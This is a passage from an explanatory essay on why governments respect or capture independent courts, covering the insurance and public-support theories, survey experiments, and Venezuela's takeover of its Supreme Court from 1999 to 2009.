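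The assumption that defiance destroys the court for good matters just as much. If the parties could restore the court after three periods, a party with even odds would gain 3 by defying it and lose 1 in each of those periods, so it would defy the court if it cared even slightly less about the future than the present. On this reasoning, politicians risk less by defying a court that they can easily restore.

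### Entrenching friendly judges

The political scientist Ran Hirschl offers a less flattering account, called hegemonic preservation, in which an elite that is losing its hold on elections moves decisions to courts because it expects judges to share its outlook. One of his main cases is Israel, where a secular elite of European Jewish origin had dominated politics for decades but faced real competition from the late 1970s. In 1992 secular politicians helped pass two basic laws on civil rights, which the Supreme Court later used to strike down legislation. Ginsburg counts the same events as evidence for the insurance theory, and the two explanations are hard to separate at the moment when a court gains power.

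They differ more in what they imply for the next government. In the example above, a court that protects both parties offers the new government something in return for obedience. Suppose instead that the court restrains the new government but will never protect it in opposition. That party gets 7 in power and still −6 out of power. Whatever its chance of winning, it does worse with the court than without it, so it has no reason to keep the court. This may help explain why the Israeli coalition that tried to weaken the Supreme Court in 2023 included the religious parties, whose voters had never belonged to the old secular elite.

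American politicians tried early on to entrench their own judges. The 1801 law that cut the Supreme Court to five seats also created 16 circuit judgeships, which the outgoing president, John Adams, filled with his supporters. Jefferson's allies in the next Congress abolished the posts in 1802. Hungary's governing party made a much longer attempt after 2010.

A milder version now occurs in some American states. *Gerryshopping* (Sopko 2026) describes legislatures that change the structure, jurisdiction or membership of state courts so that friendlier judges will hear certain cases. Those judges would stay on after the majority lost an election. Sopko calls this benefit to legislators "policy insurance", though it protects only the side that made the changes.

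Loyal judges may also be poor insurance for the politicians who appoint them. Gretchen Helmke, whose work Popova describes, found that Argentine Supreme Court justices began ruling against governments that looked likely to fall, apparently to protect themselves from the next government. If judges who depend on whoever is in power have good reason to turn on a former patron, a politician who fears prosecution needs judges whom nobody controls.

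### Whether uncertain founders build stronger courts

Ginsburg tested his prediction on 18 post-communist countries that adopted constitutional courts. He measured the largest party's dominance by its lead in seat share over the second-largest party, usually in the first election after the constitution. The lead was 59 percentage points in Romania and 4 in the Czech Republic. He compared this lead with three features of each court and with an index that combined them.

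| Feature of the court | Change when the largest party's lead is 10 points wider | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | About one fewer | 95% |
| Length of term | About 0.3 years shorter | 75% |
| Access for citizens or ordinary courts | Less likely | 70% |
| Combined index | Lower | 97% |

All the results are in the direction the theory predicts, but only those for the number of judges and the index are statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. The number of judges is the least convincing of the three features. Ginsburg argues that more judges make more accurate decisions, but a large court is not obviously more independent than a small one, and governments often add seats to capture a court.

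The test also covers only formal independence. Belarus had almost no gap between its largest parties and gave its judges 11-year terms, so its court should have been strong. But President Alexander Lukashenko brought the court under his control in 1996, two years after the constitution came into force. Ginsburg's results are therefore some evidence of what founders want, but little evidence of whether later governments tolerate an independent court.

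### Whether the insurance pays out

If courts are insurance, they should protect people who have lost power. Earlier work had mostly assumed that they do. Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, tested this by examining what happened to national leaders who left office between 1960 and 2004. Leaders in countries with more independent courts were significantly more likely to escape punishment. This result may overstate the courts' effect, because countries with independent courts may also have less vindictive politicians.

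The chance of losing is only part of what determines how much insurance someone wants. People also consider how bad the loss would be. Epperly and Zeng (2025), in *The Demand for Insurance*, therefore multiply the two:

demand = competition × (1 + share of former leaders punished).

Competition runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how united the opposition is and how much of the legislature it controls. The share punished is the proportion of a country's leaders since the Second World War whom it imprisoned, exiled or killed after they left office. In 1970 it was over 60 percent in Venezuela, 12.5 percent in Costa Rica and zero in India. If two countries both score 0.4 for competition, but one has punished all its former leaders and the other none, demand is 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

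The invented game gives the same result. If the loss from being out of power without a court is 10 instead of 6, a party with a 60 percent chance of holding power will obey once d reaches about 0.63, down from 0.94.

Epperly and Zeng compared demand for judicial independence with actual independence in 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006, covering more than 2,200 country-years. A country's courts were more independent in years when demand was higher. Because they followed the same countries over time, lasting differences between countries, such as different legal traditions, cannot explain the result.

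Cause and effect are harder to establish, since weak courts may be the reason a country punished its former leaders. Epperly and Zeng tried to get around this by isolating changes in demand for insurance that courts should not have caused. They predicted demand from oil production, which helps governments stay in office, and from the punishment of former leaders in neighbouring countries. In a version that added foreign aid, moving from the lower quartile of demand to the upper one raised judicial independence by one standard deviation, a large effect.

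The method requires that oil, aid and events in neighboring countries affect courts only through politicians' demand for insurance. That is doubtful. For example, a government with oil money may neglect its courts because it cares less about reassuring investors. The study also assumes that obeying judges is equally burdensome everywhere. Even so, it is the best statistical evidence for the theory, because it measures more of the calculation that the theory attributes to politicians.

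### Weak governments that press judges harder

Popova argues that competition has the opposite effect in new democracies. A government that fears defeat can protect the courts as insurance, but it can also use them to avoid losing. Judges can remove an opposition leader from the ballot, convict a party's donors of tax evasion or uphold a ban on its rallies. Such rulings do more damage where parties are weak. Popova contrasts Russia's Liberal Democratic Party, which could not have survived without Vladimir Zhirinovsky, with the British Labour Party, which could easily survive without Tony Blair.

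Pressuring judges is also easier and less risky in new democracies. Officials there have often inherited informal ways of doing it, and the press may be too inexperienced or frightened to expose them. As an election approaches, more cases matter to the government, including business disputes involving the opposition's backers. More judges then come under pressure, and each has to decide whether to resist without knowing whether the others will.

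Popova tested the insurance theory by comparing courts during Ukraine's 2002 parliamentary campaign with those during Russia's 2003 campaign. According to Aydın's summary, the Ukrainian election was more competitive, and Ukrainian politicians had a stronger incentive to interfere with judges. Popova found that Russian courts were more independent, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Popova's comparison calls for caution, because two countries can differ in many other ways. Vladimir Putin's government also had means other than the courts, so it did not need to win every case. It changed the rules on party registration before the 2007 election, and Popova argues that this effectively destroyed two liberal parties. Russian judges may have been free mainly in cases the government did not mind losing, where losing would do it little harm. This is the selection problem again, so Popova's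 evidence is stronger on why weak governments pressure judges than on whether strong ones respect them.

Her argument also exposes a gap in the game above, which assumes that capturing the court doesn't change either party's chances of winning. Suppose two parties start with even odds. An independent court gives each an expected 3 per period. If the governing party captures the court and this raises its chance of winning to p, it can expect 16p − 6 per period, which equals 3 when p is 0.5625. If capture adds more than 6.25 percentage points to the government's chances, a captured court is therefore worth more to it than an independent one, both now and later, and caring more about the future no longer gives it a reason to keep the court independent.

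Harsh punishment of losers makes capturing the court less tempting, but only up to a point. If the harm from losing without a court's protection is 10 instead of 6, the captured court has to raise the government's chances of winning to 65 percent. A court that can ban the main opposition leader might well do that.

Aydın tested whether the effect of political competition on judicial independence depends on how democratic a country is. The study used averages for 2000 to 2008 from 97 countries that held contested elections. It measured competition by the gap between the two largest parties' seat shares, and independence by an expert survey scored from 0 to 10. The democracy score left out elections and the rule of law to avoid measuring competition and courts twice.

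| Country's democracy score (0 to 1) | Predicted independence with least competition | Predicted independence with most competition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 6 | About 2 |
| 0.9 | About 4 | About 7 |

Competition was associated with greater independence in countries that scored above roughly 0.8 on democracy, and with less independence in those below 0.3. Between those scores, the study found no clear effect. The negative association depends on relatively few countries, since most of the sample scored high on democracy. The study also compares countries with one another, so it does not show what happens when competition increases within one of them.

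Some of those countries were barely democracies. Cameroon, where Paul Biya had been president since 1982, had the lowest score. In *(Re)examining the insurance model of judicial independence across democracies*, Epperly argues that the definition of democracy matters especially in these tests. A stricter definition may be why Epperly and Zeng found a positive effect. The harm Aydın found may come mostly from places where governments hold elections but can largely control who wins.

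Governments can also misjudge the consequences of capturing a court. In December 2004 President Lucio Gutiérrez of Ecuador, who had recently survived an impeachment attempt, worked with allies in Congress to replace 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges. The new judges dropped corruption charges against two former presidents. Crowds rioted, and Congress removed Gutiérrez the following year.

### Legislatures too divided to act

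Political competition might also help courts even when no politician wants insurance. A divided legislature struggles to pass laws, including laws that punish judges. Boston, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, argue that courts gain independence partly because such legislatures leave decisions to them. In 2009, for example, Democrats held large majorities in both chambers of Congress and had promised to oppose the federal law denying recognition to same-sex marriages. A repeal bill with 120 co-sponsors died in a subcommittee, and the Supreme Court struck down part of the law in 2013.

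In their model, a legislator gives something up to support a reform and benefits fully only if it passes and he or she wins re-election. When the majority is small or the seat is at risk, the legislator has less reason to make that sacrifice and may prefer to leave the matter to judges. This holds even if the other party has no chance of repealing the reform later, so the explanation does not depend on insurance.

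Boston and colleagues tested the insurance theory on 44 democracies, using 936 country-years of data. One measure was the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties, which is about 0.5 with two equal parties and about 0.8 with five. A second measure combined several signs of electoral competition, such as how often seats change hands. Courts were more independent where either measure was higher. Large swings in party control, which they treat as the closest test of insurance, had no detectable effect.

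That last result is weak evidence against insurance, because the data on swings covered only 55 observations in 14 European countries. A large swing may also surprise politicians, who insure against losses they expect. The more serious problem for the theory is that the competition that makes politicians want protection also makes it harder for them to attack judges, so a simple correlation between competition and independence fits both explanations.

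The studies by Boston and colleagues and by Epperly and Zeng both used Linzer and Staton's measure of actual independence, so any error in that measure could affect both in the same way.

### Rulers who do not face real elections

Researchers disagree about whether the theory works in autocracies. Epperly, in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*, argues that competition should matter more in autocracies than in democracies, because losing office is much more dangerous. Gibler, Randazzo and Reid, in *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, agree with research that finds the theory inadequate until a country becomes democratic.

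Davis (2024), in *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, tested the theory in autocracies between 1960 and 2010. She estimated each ruler's risk of losing power from the ruler's age, civil unrest and economic crises, and compared it with judicial independence across 2,212 country-years, again using Linzer and Staton's measure. Higher risk was associated with more independent courts, but the effect was small. A one-unit rise in the risk score was associated with a rise in judicial independence of only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

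Even if the effect is real, insurance may not be the reason for it. An insecure ruler may be too weak to control judges, as a divided legislature is. Most autocrats lose power through coups or uprisings, and people who have just seized power by force may not care what a judge thinks of how they treat the old ruler. The theory therefore seems less plausible for autocracies than for democracies, whether the correlation is positive or negative.

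### The version that survives

These tests indicate that more competition produces more independent courts only under certain conditions. Politicians have reason to protect courts when they expect to lose power at some point and return later, when control of the judges would not decide the next election, and when the court would protect them as well as their rivals. Established democracies with durable parties are the most likely to meet these conditions, and the evidence for the theory is strongest there.

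The insurance theory also applies better to constitutional courts than to ordinary ones. Popova points out that a constitutional ruling binds future governments, which is what a party expecting defeat wants. A trial over a candidate's registration mostly affects the current election. The same government might therefore strengthen its constitutional court while telling a local judge how to decide a registration case.

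Even this version cannot explain what happened in 1937. After its landslide, Roosevelt's party had little reason to fear losing power soon, so under the insurance theory its senators should have been willing to pack the Court. But most of the senators who voted to send the bill back to committee were Democrats.

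## From the 1990s: public support and other reasons governments obey

Roosevelt's senators had little reason to want insurance in 1937, but they had to answer to voters. From the late 1990s, the political scientist Georg Vanberg used this accountability to explain why governments obey courts. If voters value a court, they may punish a government that evades its rulings. A government that expects this will obey even if it doesn't need the court's protection itself.

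### A rule for when governments obey

A simplified version of Vanberg's account fits on one line. Suppose a court strikes down a policy worth v to the government, which can keep the policy by evading the ruling. Voters notice the evasion with probability t and then impose a cost b, for example by voting for someone else. Evasion is worth v − t × b, and obedience, which gives up the policy, is worth zero. The government therefore obeys if

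t × b > v.

| Value of the policy (v) | Cost voters impose (b) | Chance of notice needed for obedience (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | Above 0.4 |
| 4 | 5 | Above 0.8 |
| 8 | 10 | Above 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 or less | No chance is high enough |

Vanberg worked mainly on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which is popular but has often failed to get its way. When the court strikes down a law, the legislature that passed it usually writes the replacement. Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* describes two replacements in which legislators conceded very little.

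In August 1995 the court struck down a Bavarian rule that required a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. More than 30,000 people protested in Munich, and a campaign collected over 700,000 signatures against the ruling. In December the Bavarian parliament passed a new law that still put a cross in every classroom. If parents objected on serious grounds of belief, the school principal had to look for a compromise that respected the majority's wishes as far as possible.

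The other case concerned money for political parties. In 1992 the court struck down a fixed payment to every party with at least 2 percent of the vote. Two years later the federal parliament introduced a payment of one mark per vote, plus a supplement of 0.30 marks for each of a party's first five million votes. Every party with at least five million votes therefore received the same supplement, 1.5 million marks.

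The rule explains the two evasions differently. Everyone in Bavaria could see what the government was doing, so t was close to 1. But many voters wanted the crosses to stay, which made b low or even negative. The party finance formula was too technical for most voters to notice. All the established parties also gained from it, so an angry voter had few alternatives.

Vanberg's evidence that public support can make governments obey comes from an early clash between the court and Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor. Staton (2004) summarises it in *Judicial Policy Implementation in Mexico City and Mérida*. Adenauer accepted a very unwelcome ruling because the court had strong public support. He had tried to persuade voters that a government could disobey some of the court's decisions, but this seems to have increased opposition to him.

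*Efficacious judging on apex courts* notes that strong versions of this theory predict no attacks on judges, because judges would always avoid the rulings that provoke a government. The theory also predicts that governments will avoid passing laws that a popular court would strike down, yet they regularly pass them. Schroeder (2018) explains this with a model in which governments take the risk because courts face outside constraints on how they use judicial review. Miscalculation is another possible explanation, since nobody can observe t or b in advance.

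### Two Mexican politicians

Staton applied Vanberg's account to Mexico and compared two politicians from the same party who lost cases in the Supreme Court. President Ernesto Zedillo's government had rescued failing banks and wanted to move their bad loans into the public debt. Some of those loans had gone to the bankers' own relatives, and one banker said he had used others to fund the governing party's 1994 campaign. The lower house of Congress asked for the records, and the government refused. On 24 August 2000 the court ordered Zedillo to have them delivered within 30 days, and within hours he gave the order.

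Víctor Cervera, the governor of Yucatán, fought for months to keep control of the council that ran his state's elections. A federal electoral tribunal twice struck down his party's method of choosing the council, then appointed one of its own. Party activists kept the new members out of their building, so for almost two months Yucatán had two electoral councils. In March 2001 the state legislature passed a law merging them, which put the dispute outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The Supreme Court struck down that law. Cervera promised to comply but did not release the council's money until 28 April, 12 days after the court's deadline and a month before the election.

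Staton argues that the cases were alike in visibility, political importance and public support for the court, but differed in how much damage voters could do to each man. He therefore divides b into voters' willingness to punish defiance and their capacity to do so. A large majority may want a ruling enforced, but it can do little if the government rigs elections, or if voters must also weigh many other issues when choosing a party.

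Two cases are not enough to establish this. Zedillo's party had lost the presidency that July, so his opponents would soon have had the records anyway. Keeping them secret was probably worth less to him than the electoral council was to Cervera, in which case v differed as well as b.

### Clear orders and vague ones

A court can make it easier for the public to tell whether a government has obeyed a ruling. The UK Supreme Court gives journalists summaries of its cases, which makes it harder for a government to misdescribe a ruling. A court can also name the official who must act and set a deadline.

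Judges nonetheless often write vaguely. Staton and Vanberg (2008), in *The Value of Vagueness*, explain this as a trade-off. Vague wording puts less pressure on officials, but it lets them use local knowledge. It also protects the court's reputation, because it is hard to prove that a government has defied an unclear order.

Suppose b is 10, and t is 0.7 for a clear order and 0.2 for a vague one. If the policy is worth 4 to the government, the government obeys a clear order but not a vague one. If the policy is worth 9, the government evades either order, and the public has a 70 percent chance of seeing it defy the court if the order is clear, but only a 20 percent chance if the order is vague. Judges who expect defiance may therefore write a vague order to hide it.

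*Rational Remedies* found that states complied more with clearly worded orders from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states in the Americas. Some of that difference may arise because the less clear orders set harder tasks, so a court could not count on the same improvement from writing every order clearly.

Governments also try to influence what voters notice. Cervera said that the Supreme Court's decision contained more politics than law. It is less risky to claim that obeying is impossible. *Evaluating Excuses*, by Driscoll, Krehbiel and colleagues, found in a German survey experiment that people were more forgiving of officials who blamed a lack of resources for not carrying out a policy than of officials who objected on principle. The difference was small, and blaming the pandemic did not help.

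### What voters learn from a ruling

Voters value the court in Vanberg's account, but they need not care about courts at all in a model Matthew Stephenson published in 2004. Stephenson's voters want to know whether a government's action is good for them, but often cannot tell. They can learn something from a court's ruling because the judges have looked at the action closely and do not share all of the government's interests.

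In an invented example, voters think before any ruling that an emergency decree has a 30 percent chance of being an abuse of power. They know roughly how often each kind of court strikes down abusive decrees and proper ones.

| Court | Abusive decrees it strikes down | Proper decrees it strikes down | Chance of abuse if it strikes the decree down | Chance of abuse if it upholds the decree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
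| Independent | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Captured | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Always hostile | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |

The 77 percent is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1). If voters turn against a government once they think abuse is more likely than not, only a ruling from the independent court will change their minds. They learn nothing from a captured court or from one that opposes whatever the government does. A leader who can convince voters that the judges are political enemies therefore gains almost as much as by capturing the court.

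In the model, voters also have a selfish reason to defend an independent court, since they lose a source of information without it. But this reason applies only if they cannot judge the policy for themselves, and Bavarian parents already knew whether they wanted a cross in the classroom.

### Testing the theory on voters during the pandemic

Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson (2025), in *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, ran experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland during the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments were imposing similar measures of doubtful legality. In one experiment, respondents read about a government that wanted to approve a vaccine before it had cleared the usual process. In another, they read about a lockdown. Some read that the country's highest court had upheld the policy, and others that the court had struck it down but the government had gone ahead anyway.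 The researchers assigned these versions at random, so any difference in support came from the court's decision.

In the United States and Germany, people were less supportive when the government had defied the court. In Hungary and Poland, where governments had by then taken control of much of the judiciary, the court's decision made no difference. Support for the rule of law was high in all four countries, so indifference to the law does not explain the contrast. The results fit Stephenson's model, in which voters ignore courts they do not think are independent, although four countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

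Nelson explains in Penn State's *Professor’s new book examines public perceptions of independent courts* that judicial approval did little to increase support for controversial policies. This fits the account above less well, because a ruling that upholds a policy should reassure voters, as in the last column of the table above. If this result holds more widely, a government gains less public support from a friendly court than it might hope.

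The effects were also modest. Nelson told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that they appeared only among some people, mainly those committed to the rule of law. The researchers measured that commitment with four statements, two of them about governments. The table gives the share of people who agreed with each in surveys that began in March 2020.

| Statement | United States | United Kingdom | Spain | Germany |
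|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should ignore the highest court when it hinders the government's work | 13% | 25% | 19% | 13% |
| The government may disregard the law to deal with a difficult situation | 19% | 32% | 35% | 30% |

In every country surveyed, fewer people would excuse ignoring a court than would excuse breaking the law in a crisis. The answers also predicted whether people would say, a year later, that a national leader could ever be justified in postponing an election. Americans with the strongest commitment to the rule of law were 56 percentage points less likely to say so than those with the weakest. The gap was 39 points in Hungary, 36 in Germany and 16 in Poland.

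Court rulings may matter because voters otherwise pay little attention to whether a government acts legally. Lowande and Rogowski surveyed more than 8,000 American adults during the pandemic for *Executive Power in Crisis*. They found no evidence that people judged a policy differently when the executive imposed it alone instead of going through the legislature.

These experiments test only part of Vanberg's rule. The experimenters told every respondent what the government had done, so t was in effect 1, and they recorded opinions, not votes. They also used famous national courts, which probably get more attention than a district judge would. The experiments are good evidence that some voters will think worse of a government for defying a court they trust, but they do not show that enough voters would notice the defiance or vote against the government because of it.

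### How politicians and past disobedience affect public reactions

A British experiment suggests that voters' respect for a ruling depends partly on politicians. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval before starting negotiations to leave the European Union. *Compensation and Compliance* (2019) reports a survey of 3,287 British voters that began two days later. Overall, 71 percent said people should accept the decision as final, and 29 percent wanted an effort to change it.

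Some randomly chosen respondents also read that the Conservative government or the Labour opposition had promised to comply. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share who accepted the ruling.

| Voters | After the Conservative pledge | After the Labour pledge |
|---|---|---|
| All | +4 (could be chance) | +8 |
| Voted Conservative in 2015 | +13 | +9 |
| Voted Labour in 2015 | About 0 | +8 |

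The government's promise persuaded only its own supporters, while the opposition's promise had a wider effect. Judges could also increase acceptance themselves. The court had also decided that the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish parliaments did not need to be consulted, which removed an obstacle to leaving. Among people who had voted to leave, acceptance was 64 percent for those told about this decision and 56 percent for those who were not. Reminding people that the judges had attended elite universities made no difference, though this was much milder than the newspapers' attacks on them.

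Respondents were asked whether they accepted the ruling, not whether they would punish a government for defying it. The 13-point effect is still a problem for Vanberg's account. If a leader's supporters respect a ruling more when the leader promises to obey it, they may respect it less when the leader promises to resist. The experiment did not test this, but if it is true, a government could lower b just by announcing that it will defy the ruling.

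Publicity can also have unexpected effects. In Colombia anyone can ask a judge for a quick order, called a *tutela*, to protect a constitutional right, but officials often fail to carry these orders out. *Public Reactions to Noncompliance with Judicial Orders* (2021) estimated how often this happened by tracking such orders, then told people the rate in three survey experiments. Most found noncompliance highly unacceptable, and mitigating circumstances made little difference. But their reactions also depended on the rate they had expected. If the rate were 30 percent, for example, someone who had guessed 10 percent would be shocked, while someone who had guessed 60 percent might be relieved.

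A court therefore takes a risk if it publishes its compliance record where people are already cynical. Publicizing a single case of an official ignoring an order seems safer, because it makes voters more likely to notice him or her without showing them that disobedience is rarer than they thought.

### When voters side with the leader

Voters who already oppose a government have no support to withdraw, so the political penalty for defying a court has to come from the leader's own side, as Nelson told the Niskanen Center. Suppose 52 of every 100 voters support a leader and 5 of those 52 would leave over an act of defiance. Support falls to 47, and the leader loses the next election. If the leader persuades 4 of those 5 that the judges are partisan, support falls only to 51, which is still a majority. A leader who starts with 65 supporters would keep a majority even after losing all 5.

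If a government gains more voters than it loses by defying a court, b is negative and the rule reverses. The court can no longer protect itself by making evasion visible, because the government wants people to see it. This was roughly Bavaria's situation in 1995, and it is likely to arise whenever a ruling helps an unpopular minority or people outside the country. If a trailing state won a case against a leading state, it would have no voters in the leading state to punish a refusal to obey.

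Some evidence suggests that democratic values restrain partisanship in these disputes. Driscoll and colleagues varied the offending leader's party and found that their main result held. Engst and Gschwend asked people in nine European countries to choose between hypothetical judicial reforms and found consistent support for independent courts. But growing polarisation and declining trust in courts are straining that support.

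Evidence from a real dispute is less encouraging. In 2017 Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the re-election of President Uhuru Kenyatta, then upheld his victory in the repeat election. Bartels, Horowitz and Kramon (2021) surveyed the same people before and after the repeat. Support for the court's powers shifted along party lines. It fell among those whose side had lost but remained moderately high. People with stronger democratic principles were no less likely to turn against the court, and some of those principles were associated with a larger backlash.

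I would give the Kenyan result more weight than the experiments, because reading a paragraph about an imaginary lockdown cannot make people as angry as losing an election. Even the American pattern may have changed. Nelson told Penn State that Democrats and Republicans had been equally committed to the rule of law while the book was in preparation, but that preliminary later data suggested the parties now differed. If voters will not defend a court, the government's obedience has to depend on something else.

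### Governments too divided to retaliate

A government that wants to punish judges or change their powers usually needs a law, and a law may need the agreement of two chambers and a president. If each has a 50% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all three agree is one in eight. Agreement is much more likely when one party controls all three.

The two Mexican cases fit this explanation about as well as they fit Staton's. The lower house of Congress was suing Zedillo, so he had little hope of passing a new law to keep the bank records secret. Cervera's party held 15 of the 25 seats in a single-chamber legislature and changed the law repeatedly to escape the courts. The broadest evidence comes from Boston and colleagues, who found that courts were more independent in democracies with more divided legislatures, though the insurance theory predicts the same pattern.

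Division between the branches does not stop a president from ignoring a ruling, and rival branches may also agree to evade a court. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the US Supreme Court struck down the one-house legislative veto, which had let a single chamber of Congress cancel an agency's decision without passing a new law. Vanberg reports that by the end of 1992 Congress had put legislative vetoes into more than 200 new statutes, most of which gave particular committees a say. Congress kept some control over the agencies, and the agencies presumably got wider powers than Congress would otherwise have given them, so neither had much reason to complain. Few voters had heard of the practice.

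### Courts that are useful to rulers

Some rulers obey courts because courts are useful to them. A ruler cannot watch every local official, but citizens who can sue will report abuses without being asked. Investors are more willing to build a factory if a judge could stop the government from seizing it. Vanberg (2004), in *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency*, mentions other scholars' suggestion that legislators may also learn from judicial review how their laws work in practice.

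Russia is a clear example of a government using courts against lower officials. In the 1990s its Constitutional Court often ruled for the central government against regions that claimed sovereignty, and the regions routinely ignored the rulings. In late 2001 President Vladimir Putin pushed through a law that set strict deadlines for obeying the court and penalised regional governments that missed them, but exempted federal bodies. Putin had good reason to make the regions obey the court, but the exemption suggests that he did not intend to bind his own government in the same way.

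Egypt's rulers had a stronger personal reason to obey. President Anwar Sadat created the Supreme Constitutional Court in 1979, and the political scientist Tamir Moustafa argues that Sadat wanted to reassure investors after years of nationalisation. The court also struck down election laws in 1987 and 1990, and President Hosni Mubarak accepted the dissolution of parliament both times. These were hard rulings for an autocrat to obey, though his party won the elections that followed. After the court demanded judicial supervision of elections in 2000, the government chose a new chief justice from outside the court, who added more judges.

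Investors' needs therefore gave the court limited protection for some time. Investors mostly want judges to enforce contracts and protect property, and a ruler may be able to offer that while taking control of the court that hears political cases.

### Officials who must carry out the decision

A leader who wants to defy a court usually needs officials to help, for example by signing a payment, guarding a prisoner or drafting a regulation. Those officials may refuse to do something a judge has declared unlawful, either on principle or for fear of liability. Agencies also have a reason to comply because they deal with courts for longer than most leaders do and appear before the same judges repeatedly.

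In *Explaining federal bureaucratic compliance with supreme court opinions*, Spriggs (1997) studied how US federal agencies responded to Supreme Court opinions from the 1953 to 1990 terms. Agencies generally complied, though sometimes in ways that served their own interests. Compliance varied with features of the opinion and the agency, and with support from outside groups. Spriggs thinks open defiance was absent mainly because the agencies and the Court depended on each other.

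This is good evidence about ordinary government but weaker evidence about a crisis, because presidents seldom ordered agencies to defy the Court in those years, and judges may have avoided the rulings most likely to provoke such an order. A leader who can replace officials also needs only one who is willing to carry out an order. In 1973, two officials in Nixon's Justice Department refused to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, but the next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed him.

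Whether a government obeys also depends a lot on whether defiance requires anyone to act. Truman could not have kept the steel mills in 1952 without people to run them, so their refusal would have hurt him. In Yucatán, the tribunal's staff demanded 38 million pesos for the new electoral council in January 2001, but Cervera could delay the money for more than three months as long as his finance department did nothing.

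## 1999 to 2026: Venezuela's captured court, compared with Colombia, El Salvador and Mexico

The explanations above concern governments that lose in court and must decide whether to obey. Venezuela's government has rarely faced that decision since about 2005, because its highest court stopped ruling against it. The government's supporters took over the court in several steps, and voters and judges accepted the earliest ones.

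### The old Supreme Court gives way

Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote. He promised a new constitution and cleaner courts. The promise of cleaner courts appealed to many people outside his movement. Lawyers of all political views told Human Rights Watch that Venezuelan judges had often sold their decisions to the highest bidder.

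Venezuela's existing constitution did not provide for an assembly to replace it, but in January 1999 the Supreme Court allowed a referendum on calling one. Chávez's supporters won more than 90 percent of the assembly's seats in July. In August the assembly declared a judicial emergency and set up a commission with power to dismiss judges. The Supreme Court accepted this by eight votes to six. Its president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned and said the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered. The Daily Beast's *Will Venezuela's Impotent Supreme Court Lead to Civil War?* also calls the court's early approval of Chávez's reforms "institutional suicide".

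The concession gained the judges about four months. In December voters approved a constitution that replaced their court with a new Supreme Tribunal of Justice. In 1937 the American justices had upheld Roosevelt's laws, which gave senators a reason to drop his bill. The Venezuelan judges had nothing similar to offer, because the assembly was writing the rules under which any court would exist.

On paper, the new tribunal had strong protections. Its justices would serve a single 12-year term. Two thirds of the new National Assembly could remove a justice, but only after a separate body, the Citizen Power (the attorney general, comptroller and ombudsman), had found serious misconduct. But the constituent assembly ignored the new appointment procedure and chose the first justices itself.

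Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025) tried to estimate how much this overhaul damaged judicial independence. They compared Venezuela with a weighted mix of countries that together resembled it before the overhaul but had not radically changed their constitutions. If Venezuela then diverged from the mix, the overhaul was a likely cause. They conclude that it undermined independence under the guise of modernisation. But the method has trouble separating the effects of the events of 1999 from those of later attacks on the same courts, and the tribunal was still able to rule against Chávez three years later.

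### The coup ruling and the law of 2004

On 11 April 2002, after gunmen killed protesters in Caracas, senior officers forced Chávez out. The business leader Pedro Carmona declared himself president and dissolved the National Assembly and the tribunal. Loyal troops restored Chávez within two days. In August the tribunal refused, by 11 votes to 8, to put four of the officers on trial for rebellion. The majority reasoned that the officers had filled a power vacuum and not carried out a coup.

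Chávez's allies had picked these justices. Caracas Chronicles' *How Independent is Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice?* (2024) explains that many of them were loyal to Luis Miquelena, Chávez's right-hand man, who turned against the president after the April killings. The ruling may therefore reflect a split in the governing coalition more than a commitment to the law, since judges who follow a different patron can rule against a president without becoming any more independent.

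By early 2004 the opposition had collected signatures for a referendum to recall Chávez, which the constitution allows halfway through a president's term. The tribunal's Electoral Chamber sided with the opposition over disputed signatures, but the Constitutional Chamber, where the government had a three-to-two majority, overruled that decision. Human Rights Watch (2004) warned that the recall might end up in the courts and that the government was preparing to control them.

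In May the Assembly, where Chávez's coalition had only a slim majority, passed a law raising the number of justices from 20 to 32. Human Rights Watch explains that a nominee who failed three times to win two thirds of the Assembly could take office on a fourth vote by simple majority. All 20 sitting justices had needed two thirds. The law also gave the Assembly new ways to remove justices, and in June the Assembly annulled the appointment of Franklin Arrieche, who had written the 2002 ruling. In December it appointed 17 justices to the new and vacant seats.

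Supporters of the law said that the justices had too much work, but the law added two justices to each of the six chambers. Four sitting justices and a former one told Human Rights Watch that only two or three chambers were struggling, so at least six of the 12 new seats went to chambers that could already keep up. The tribunal's president, the attorney general and a pro-Chávez legislator assured Human Rights Watch that those in charge would use their new powers with restraint.

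In *Court Packing in Venezuela*, Mariner compares the law with Roosevelt's plan and with more recent court packing in Argentina and Peru. Chávez had a much smaller majority than Roosevelt, but it was in a single chamber and stayed united. Venezuela had no equivalent of the Democratic senators who spent five months fighting Roosevelt's bill.

### What happened to a judge who ruled the wrong way

Lower judges were even easier to control. In 2004 about four fifths of them held provisional posts, which meant a committee of the tribunal could dismiss them without a hearing.

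On 10 December 2009 Judge María Lourdes Afiuni released Eligio Cedeño, a banker whom the government accused of evading currency controls. He had spent almost three years in jail awaiting trial, although the legal limit was normally two, and a United Nations panel had called his detention arbitrary. Police arrested Afiuni the same day. Chávez demanded on television that she get 30 years in prison. She spent more than a year in a women's prison, alongside inmates she had sentenced, before a court moved her to house arrest. In 2019 another judge sentenced her to five years for corruption, though prosecutors had found no evidence that she took money.

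The government did not need to jail judges often, because every other judge could see that they too might be jailed for releasing a prisoner the government wanted held. The number of judges jailed is therefore a poor measure of the pressure they were under.

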